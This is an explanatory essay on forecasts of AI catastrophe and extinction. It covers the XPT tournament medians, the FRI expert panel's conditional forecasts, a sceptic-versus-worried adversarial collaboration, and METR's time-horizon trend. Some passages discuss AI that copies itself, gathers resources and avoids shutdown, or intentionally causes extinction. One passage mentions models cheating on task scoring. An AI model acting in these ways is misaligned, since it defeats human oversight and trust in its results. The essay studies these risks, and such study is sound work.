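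People who were better at predicting others' forecasts, as measured by their reciprocal scores, gave lower estimates of the risk. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters by this score and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts, who numbered only five. The scoring method alone may have produced this pattern, so it may not be a reason to believe the lower numbers. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so when most of the group gives a low number, those who also gave low numbers will predict it best, whether or not it is correct. The superforecasters' advantage over the experts in predicting others also came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they had been debating for years.

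### The forecasts for AI

These are the final medians, from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

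The experts' median probability of extinction from AI is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100, so some of the disagreement is about how soon the danger comes. The groups differed mainly on whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all, and less on how bad one would be. For 2100, the median probability of extinction divided by that of catastrophe is about 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts. Both groups therefore seem to have thought that most disasters large enough to kill a tenth of humanity would leave survivors, though a ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individuals believed.

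The experts gave higher estimates than the superforecasters only for risks without a long record to work from. Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004% by 2100, which is below all the upper limits that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from humanity's survival. They disagreed again on nuclear extinction, which the superforecasters put at 0.07% and the experts at roughly 0.5%.

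Within the groups, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. This could reflect temperament, a belief that the world is fragile, or a belief that AI would make the other dangers worse. Karger sees no way to distinguish these explanations using the data.

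The medians also don't show the extreme answers. In a discussion under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, one of the institute's analysts reports that superforecasters' first forecasts of extinction from AI by 2030 ranged from zero to 21.9%. Taken literally, a forecast of zero means that no evidence could change the person's mind, which is strange for a skilled forecaster. Some people may just write zero when they think the probability is negligible.

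It is doubtful whether anyone can express such numbers well. In the lightning experiment, the public's median for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 2%, between the superforecasters' figure and the experts', to 1 in 30 million. When the researchers later removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. As of 2024, the institute had not tried the experiment on superforecasters or experts. Both groups are more used to probabilities, so the effect should be smaller, but even an effect a hundredth as large would far exceed the gap between them.

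### Why months of debate changed so little

In their first, private forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100, the experts' median was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the medians had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Persuasion may explain little of this small convergence. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so a change in the median could partly reflect who was left. Karger thinks that those who left would not have moved much, and mentions the news at the time as another possible cause of the change.

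The debate was often thin. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote an account of it that Scott Alexander quotes on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The organisers asked people to spread their attention over at least 15 of 59 questions, but McCluskey would have preferred to concentrate on a few, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a fraction of the participants. According to the full report, the experts included well-published researchers from leading laboratories. Many superforecasters told McCluskey that recent progress was hype of the kind that had disappointed before. Another participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, by which time the original reasoning was forgotten.

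Earlier estimates may also have anchored the experts. Anyone reading up on the question would have found several numbers near 5%: Hadshar lists 5% by 2100 from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, 5% by 2070 from Joe Carlsmith and 5.8% by 2070 from the Future Fund, a grant-maker. The experts' first median of 6% is suspiciously close. Karger remembers an expert saying that he was relying on Ord's book, and a superforecaster replying that the book was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. If many experts did the same, their median mostly repeats the earlier estimates and shouldn't count as separate evidence. But the superforecasters could read those estimates too, and they started at 0.5%. Anchoring therefore cannot explain why only the experts trusted the published numbers, though it might explain why they settled near 5% in particular.

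*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, offers a psychological explanation. People have a reason to be careful when they expect their forecasts to be tested soon, but the further off the test is, the more they look for evidence that confirms what they already think. The paper reports as evidence that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short range, and overestimated how worried others were. The second finding suggests poor judgement of other people. The first is weaker support, because someone who thinks that AI becomes dangerous only above a level of capability it has not yet reached should give ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100.

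The tournament ended too early, a month before ChatGPT, but that was not the only problem. The institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and according to Alexander they mostly kept their old numbers. After reading the results, Alexander lowered his own estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33% to between 20% and 25%, still several times the experts' figure.

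### The forecasts that have come due

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the forecasters' results. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, by the institute's count (which is presumably higher than McCluskey's because it counts different deadlines as separate questions). Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more.

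| AI result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
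| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The last column gives likelihood ratios, treating each group's forecasts as a hypothesis about how fast AI improves. The four ratios multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, but the results clearly aren't independent, since all four followed from rapid progress in language models. The true ratio is probably much closer to that of a single question, perhaps 3 or 4 to 1. This is decent evidence that the experts understood AI progress better, but both groups forecast poorly. Even the experts gave the olympiad result less than one chance in eleven.

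In climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Experts forecast that hydrogen from renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. In both fields specialists expected faster progress than generalists did, which was right for AI and wrong for climate technology. The AI experts may have understood something that the superforecasters missed, or they may just have had specialists' usual optimism about their own technology, which happened to be justified in AI.

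Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the best group from the worst, a difference that chance could easily produce. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the first rule but not the second.

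The success of the simple rules is no reason to worry less about extinction. They did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that always predicts no change would have given extinction a probability of zero every year so far and been right each time, but it would have the same perfect record even if extinction were a year away.

### From accuracy in 2025 to beliefs about 2100

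The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to believe. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero.

The tournament's questions made a result like this likely. Morris, writing with the institute, points out that if people who are worried about 2100 and people who are not expect the same things in 2030, what happens in 2030 cannot show which group is right. Experts and superforecasters did agree on many of the short-range questions, and most of the questions resolved so far were not about AI. With at most 169 people, a correlation of 0.1 would also be hard to distinguish from zero. Forecasting skill may therefore still matter for judging extinction risk, even though the skill measured so far doesn't favour either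 side.

This matters more for the superforecasters' figure than for the experts'. The main reason to prefer 0.38% to 3% was that superforecasters are better at forecasting, but they did no better than the experts on these questions. They earned their reputation on questions about politics and economics with answers within about two years, and there was never much evidence that their skill would carry over to a new technology over eighty years. Skilled forecasters don't always give low estimates, either. Samotsvety, another group of forecasters with a strong record, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier catastrophe. That outcome is broader than extinction and only 13 people answered, but the difference is too large to be explained by wording alone.

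The tournament's follow-up survey is a reason to be cautious about inferring that the experts, who were right about AI progress, are probably right about extinction too. Participants estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour cheaply had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1% and the AI experts' was 6%, so the groups disagreed even when they assumed the same rapid progress. The superforecasters' underestimate of AI progress is therefore a reason to raise their unconditional estimate, but by their own reasoning to no more than about 1%. The remaining disagreement is about whether such systems would turn on people and could kill everyone, which none of the 38 questions tested.

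Hadshar reads the same survey as showing that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimate, from 0.225% to 1%, if such AI arrives. But the 0.225% is for extinction caused by AI, while the question behind the 1%, as she quotes it, did not mention a cause. In the main tournament, the superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1%, and the experts at 6%. Both groups gave the same answers when told to assume advanced AI, so the assumption may hardly have changed their estimates.

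Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' forecasts. Both could be too high if people cannot handle small probabilities, or too low if both groups have missed something. The best reason to lean towards the experts is that they did better on AI specifically, and the best reason not to is that many of them came from a community already worried about it. A reader could reasonably lean a little towards the experts on this evidence, but could not rule out the lower forecast of 0.38% or treat the experts' 3% as a ceiling.

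The next large batch of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts' view of how fast AI is advancing by 9 to 1, more strongly than any other single result so far.

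## Forecasts that depend on how AI develops

The 2022 tournament ended with two estimates of the risk from AI, 3% and 0.38%, and no way to choose between them. Neither figure shows what would change the forecasters' minds. The Forecasting Research Institute has since turned to conditional forecasts, which give the probability of a disaster if some earlier event happens. Someone who puts the risk at 10% if AI progresses rapidly and 2% if it progresses slowly has said in advance how the next few years should change their estimate.

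A person's conditional forecasts have to fit their overall one. If *C* is the earlier event and *U* is the disaster,

P(*U*) = P(*C*) × P(*U* if *C*) + P(not *C*) × P(*U* if not *C*)

The overall forecast is an average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely each case is. So someone whose estimate would rise if an event happened must lower it if the event doesn't happen.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

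The institute's largest collection of such forecasts comes from a panel that it started in June 2025 and plans to run for three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) complain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that public debates about AI are full of bold claims but rarely produce precise forecasts that could turn out wrong. Their co-author Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, also co-wrote *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, so the project includes at least one skeptic of such probabilities.

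According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Twenty of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public, whose answers the institute reweights to match the population. Not everyone replies each time, and the institute's *Wave 2* (2025) includes answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

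Each monthly survey, or wave, has a theme, such as robotics or security. Panelists explain their forecasts in writing, and they wrote 1.7 million words in the first three waves. In those waves, the four kinds of expert gave much the same forecasts of AI progress. Of 408 comparisons between two professions, 7.8% showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. This is some evidence that the results do not depend on the mix of professions, though all four could still share a mistake.

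### Slow progress and rapid progress

The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results. Panelists forecast an AI catastrophe, again with a threshold of 10% of humanity, under two assumptions about the state of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the experts' medians:

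| AI catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

In the rapid scenario, the medians imply a risk of about 0.2% a year between 2030 and 2050 and half that afterwards. The experts therefore seem to expect the risk to be highest soon after very capable AI arrives.

The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 12% for the same outcome by 2100. The new panel's experts gave a slightly lower figure, even when told to assume that AI would rival the best humans within four years. One likely reason for the difference is that the tournament recruited many of its experts from a community already worried about AI.

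Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. But the gap between 2% and 10% does not measure how much risk a government would remove by slowing AI down, because a world with slow progress may differ in other ways too. For instance, the technology may have hit a limit unrelated to policy.

The panelists also estimated the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause. In the rapid scenario, the experts' median was 15% by 2100. The institute divided each person's estimate for AI by their estimate for all causes, and the median share was 67% in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. Experts who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. The 67% may therefore include wars or plagues in which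 people used AI, as well as catastrophes caused by an unfriendly AI acting alone.

The total of 15% looks low beside the historical record. Steinhardt's rate of 0.2% a year for events that kill a tenth of humanity implies about a 14% chance of such an event by 2100, even without AI. An expert who gives 10% to AI and 15% to all causes leaves about five percentage points for everything else. That expert must either think the world has become much safer from war, famine and disease, or not have considered the record.

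### A much smaller disaster

Panelists gave far higher probabilities for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters both thought that such an event, if it happens, has a 50% chance of happening by 2035 and a 25% chance of happening by 2031. For the median expert, that implies a probability of roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

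These forecasts are only loosely connected to unfriendly AI. The event they cover could kill as few as 50 people, while an AI catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity, or 16 million times as many. The causes that forecasters mentioned most often were cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure. Such an event could even make a catastrophe less likely. Some panelists expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into passing protective laws before a catastrophe happened, though others doubted it.

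Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count towards the forecast, because Anthropic had already released the models. A forecast needs strict wording to be checkable, but strict wording can exclude events that most people would think relevant.

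### Why the medians do not combine

It is tempting to turn the two scenarios into a single number. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 30% chance and thinks that slow progress is the only alternative. Using the panel's figures, their probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 3% + 1.4% = 4.4%

Every extra ten percentage points of confidence in rapid progress adds 0.8 percentage points to the total. Once the scenario is known, the 4.4% should become 10% if progress is rapid, or 2% if it is not.

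This is correct for a person who holds exactly those beliefs, but the panel's medians may come from different people. Those who expect rapid progress may also be the ones who find it most dangerous. The table shows three imaginary experts whose medians match the numbers in the calculation.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 10% | 2% | 10% | 2.8% |
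| Second expert | 30% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.37% |
| Third expert | 80% | 10% | 50% | 42% |
| Median | 30% | 2% | 10% | 2.8% |

Combining the medians gives 4.4%, but the median of the experts' own totals is 2.8% and the mean is 15%. The right method is to calculate each expert's figure first and then take the median, as the institute did for AI's share of the total risk.

Using only two scenarios also leaves out moderate progress, which the panel's first wave included as a scenario. The risk under moderate progress would presumably be between 2% and 10%.

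### A vote share mistaken for a probability

The calculation also needs a probability of rapid progress, but the survey did not ask the panel for one. It asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. The Forecasting Research Institute presented the answers as probabilities when it announced its first results in 2025, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress.

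Readers raised two objections. First, a scenario can be the closest of three without having come true. Second, a share of the vote is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, a panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 23% while giving rapid progress no chance. The two numbers can also match. If a panelist sees a 23% chance of a transformation so obvious that the whole panel would vote for rapid progress, and expects no votes for it otherwise, the expected share and the probability are both 23%.

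The institute accepted the criticism and now reports the 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. It had asked the question that way because no instrument can measure whether progress was "rapid", and a later vote by informed people at least gives the question an answer. In a later wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, it asked panelists when the rapid scenario would arrive, which is closer to what the calculation needs.

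Even a perfect forecast of AI progress would still leave the total risk between 2% and 10%. Some people would put the risk far outside that range however fast AI progresses, and the institute had already tried to find out why.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, held in April and May 2023, in which opponents worked together to find evidence that would change their minds. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament and had argued well for that forecast. The worried group were 11 AI safety researchers and other people knowledgeable about AI, whom the organisers expected to put the probability above 10%. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested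 many of them.

The design was meant to address complaints that people in the tournament had barely engaged with one another. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's view. Most of the sceptics also questioned experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

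Participants forecast how likely AI was to cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant extinction, or a collapse that would keep the population below one million or yearly world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. Many forms of disempowerment would not count, such as machines ruling over billions of surviving people.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, but the sceptics' arguments seem to have contributed little to the change. Six worried participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said they did so because policymakers had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another did so after learning more about how often other species died out after humans arrived.

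Each side could list the other's best arguments fairly accurately, so misunderstanding does not explain the stalemate. The sceptics thought that everyone would die only if many separate things went wrong, while the worried group thought that anyone's survival would depend on many separate things going right. For AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median forecast was still 1% among the sceptics and 32% among the worried group, so they did not disagree mainly about whether a few people would survive.

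A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* took the outcome as a strong sign against the worried group. The reader wrote that if a long argument fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records, it is probably not good enough to overcome the poor record of long arguments about the future. This has some force, but the organisers had chosen the superforecasters in the study because they gave low estimates of the risk. People who had already heard and rejected the case are harder to persuade than superforecasters in general.

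### Looking for a question that would settle it

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions that could reveal by 2030 who was right. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each and four for about an hour's work. For each question, participants gave the probability of a "yes" and their estimate of the main risk if the answer was "yes". The researchers then worked out the estimate for a "no". Someone who puts the main risk at 20%, gives "yes" a 35% chance and would then go up to 28% must go down to 15.7% after a "no":

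(20% − 0.35 × 28%) / 0.65 = 15.7%

The table gives the medians for some of the questions, all with a deadline in 2030. METR is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance of "yes" | Worried: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of "yes" | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar project finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
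| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters' median for the risk reaches 5% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Participants presumably reasoned that people they trust would only do so for good reasons, but the answer would not persuade anyone who trusts different people. The median sceptic would not be swayed at all if alignment researchers changed their minds. Some popular questions were uninformative to the median person on both sides, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the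 government would require testing of AI systems.

The METR question did most to narrow the disagreement. Two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, show by how much. Blake put the risk at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR finds the three abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move, so the gap would grow to about 30.3 points. If METR does not find them, Yael would drop to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19.2. Blake gave a positive finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, so the researchers used a compromise of 22%:

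0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6

The expected gap is about one point smaller than before. On the study's logarithmic measure, the reduction is 5.35%, which the researchers convert to 1.2 points. The reduction depends on using the compromise figure instead of Yael's own 31.5%. With her figure, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because nobody with consistent beliefs can expect new evidence to lower their estimate on average.

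To be consistent, a sceptic must also think a large increase in their estimate unlikely. A person who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a one-in-ten chance of later putting it at 1%. Combinations of several surprises might have explained more of the gap, but the study's questions did not cover them.

The conditional forecasts were not very stable. One question described two AI disasters within three years, the second much larger than the first. The worried participants' median estimate of the main risk if this happened was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour. The group first saw the disasters as a reason to worry more and later as a reason to worry less, perhaps because people thought about how governments would react. Participants in this group also expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet three of them lowered theirs during the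 project because of attention from policymakers.

### A disagreement about unfriendly AI in particular

Both groups expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, with a median probability of 88% in the worried group and 90% among the sceptics. But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics argued that important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might decide not to use the most powerful systems widely.

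The gap between the two groups was widest on the threat from unfriendly AI. The worried group's median probability that an AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 12%, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%. For extinction through people misusing AI, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%, a ratio of about 17. The two groups were much closer on a wider range of harms over a thousand years, including a halving of the population or very low well-being.

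| When AI first causes such a harm | Worried | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in this period | 60% | 70% |

The sceptics' figures add up to more than 100% because each is a separate median. Many sceptics called their own estimates worryingly high, so they were more concerned than the label "sceptic" suggests.

### One answer four years early

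At least one of the questions now has an answer. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that month, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The question about mathematics was based on the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, and requires that prompts to an AI system produced the key pieces of the solution. The proof seems to meet this criterion, though the rules leave the verdict to researchers at Open Philanthropy.

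The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the worried group 10%, so the result favours the sceptics by 2 to 1. That is weak evidence, since it comes from a ten-minute guess, but the forecasts do show that the people most worried about AI don't always expect the fastest progress. In 2025 the larger panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040.

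The median estimates of the main risk given such a solution were 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptics, the same as their final estimates, so the proof should hardly affect their views on extinction. The METR question matters more and remains open until the end of 2030. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) judged the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models to be low, mainly because their capabilities were limited. This suggests that METR had not found all three abilities in them. If nobody finds all three by the deadline, the median worried participant would still put the risk at 22.8% and the median sceptic at 0.1%.

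## Extrapolating the growth of AI capability

The panel's experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 five times higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow, so evidence about the pace of progress should affect their estimates. The best-known measure of that pace is METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when an AI model completes it with a 50% success rate. METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), puts the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 it was about an hour. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold each year.

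### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has a collection of over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organization pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do them as quickly as they can. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needed an hour and another needed four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates.

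An AI model then attempts each task six times. Reviewers check for runs in which the model cheated on the scoring, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the chance of success for a task of any length. A simple version of the curve is

1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1/2. With a horizon of two hours and *b* equal to 1, the model has a 67% chance on a one-hour task and a 33% chance on a four-hour task. It reaches 80% only on tasks of half an hour, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon.

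The horizon measures how difficult a task AI models can do, and they usually finish such tasks several times faster than people. Success also varies a lot between tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's professionals start each task without background knowledge of the project, like new employees, so someone who already knew it would often need less time.

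### From 27 hours to a working month

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. If the trend continues, the time until models have a horizon that long is

log₂(167 / 27) = 2.63 doublings

2.63 × 3.6 = 9.5 months

That would be early September 2027. A model with this horizon would succeed about half the time on month-long software projects with clear instructions and a checkable result.

The calculation assumes that growth stays exponential. METR found that an exponential fitted the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola (which would reach infinity at a finite date). It rejected an S-shaped curve because it had seen no slowdown. But the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. If the time horizon followed a standard S-curve with a ceiling of 270 hours, its growth rate at 27 hours would still be 90% of the original,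 so a doubling time that began at 3.6 months would have lengthened only to 4. Such a small change would be hard to notice in the measurements, even though the horizon could never grow by another factor of ten.

### Changing tasks and uncertain timings

METR's choice of tasks affects the trend. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and estimated the best model's horizon at about 50 minutes and the doubling time at about seven months. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models were the same. METR (2026) thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

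By then the best models could complete nearly all of the tasks, so their 50% points depended on a handful of very long ones. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) discusses METR's estimate of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 27-hour figure comes from longer tasks that METR has since added, so it is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Still, the rise from 50 minutes to 27 hours is five doublings, or one every four months since March 2025, which is too large to result from a modest change in the tasks.

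The human timings are also uncertain, because METR's method ignores failed attempts and treats an average of a few people as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for this. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but including failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the timings as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

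An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor shifts the trend up or down without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by giving the hardest tasks to the strongest people. This cannot be checked with the public data, but if it is true, those tasks are harder than their times suggest, and AI has improved faster than the trend indicates.

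### Tasks that a computer cannot mark

Much of the recent progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by strengthening whatever behaviour earned a good score. It works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, including most of METR's tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had recently sped up on three measures of capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress may not have sped up where answers are harder to check.

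METR's November tests included some hard-to-score tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on such tasks too, but nobody has measured a time horizon for judgement.

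Data from inside AI companies give a lower horizon than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents succeed at its own research tasks. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October figures imply a 50% horizon of roughly two hours. They also imply that the horizon is growing fast, because agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the software that serves models to users.

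In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that METR's trend is badly misleading about real work. At an 80% success rate, he puts the horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) give figures 33 and 41 times higher. Part of that gap comes from how people measure task length, since an expert who knows the project may finish up to ten times faster than METR's professionals. Another part may come from tasks that nobody could do. If 15% of a company's requests are too vague or impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this, but the size of the correction is a guess. His evidence is a good reason not to apply the 27-hour figure to office work, but it is weaker evidence that progress there is slow.

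### Limits on computing power

Limited computing power may also slow progress. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay responding to the January 2026 revision, attributes the faster pace since 2024 to reinforcement learning and expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies could increase spending on this kind of training very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of all computing and grows tenfold a year while the total grows threefold, its share rises to 3%, 11% and 37% over three years. It would exceed 100% in the fourth, so from then on it can grow only as fast as the total. The argument is sensible, but the November measurements show no slowdown yet.

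AI may also be speeding up its own development. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. It saw no obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

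The table repeats the calculation for a working month with different assumptions.

| Assumption | Horizon now | Doubling time | Time until 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trend continues | 27 hours | 3.6 months | 9.5 months |
| Human timings make the horizon 2.3 times too low | 62 hours | 3.6 months | 5 months |
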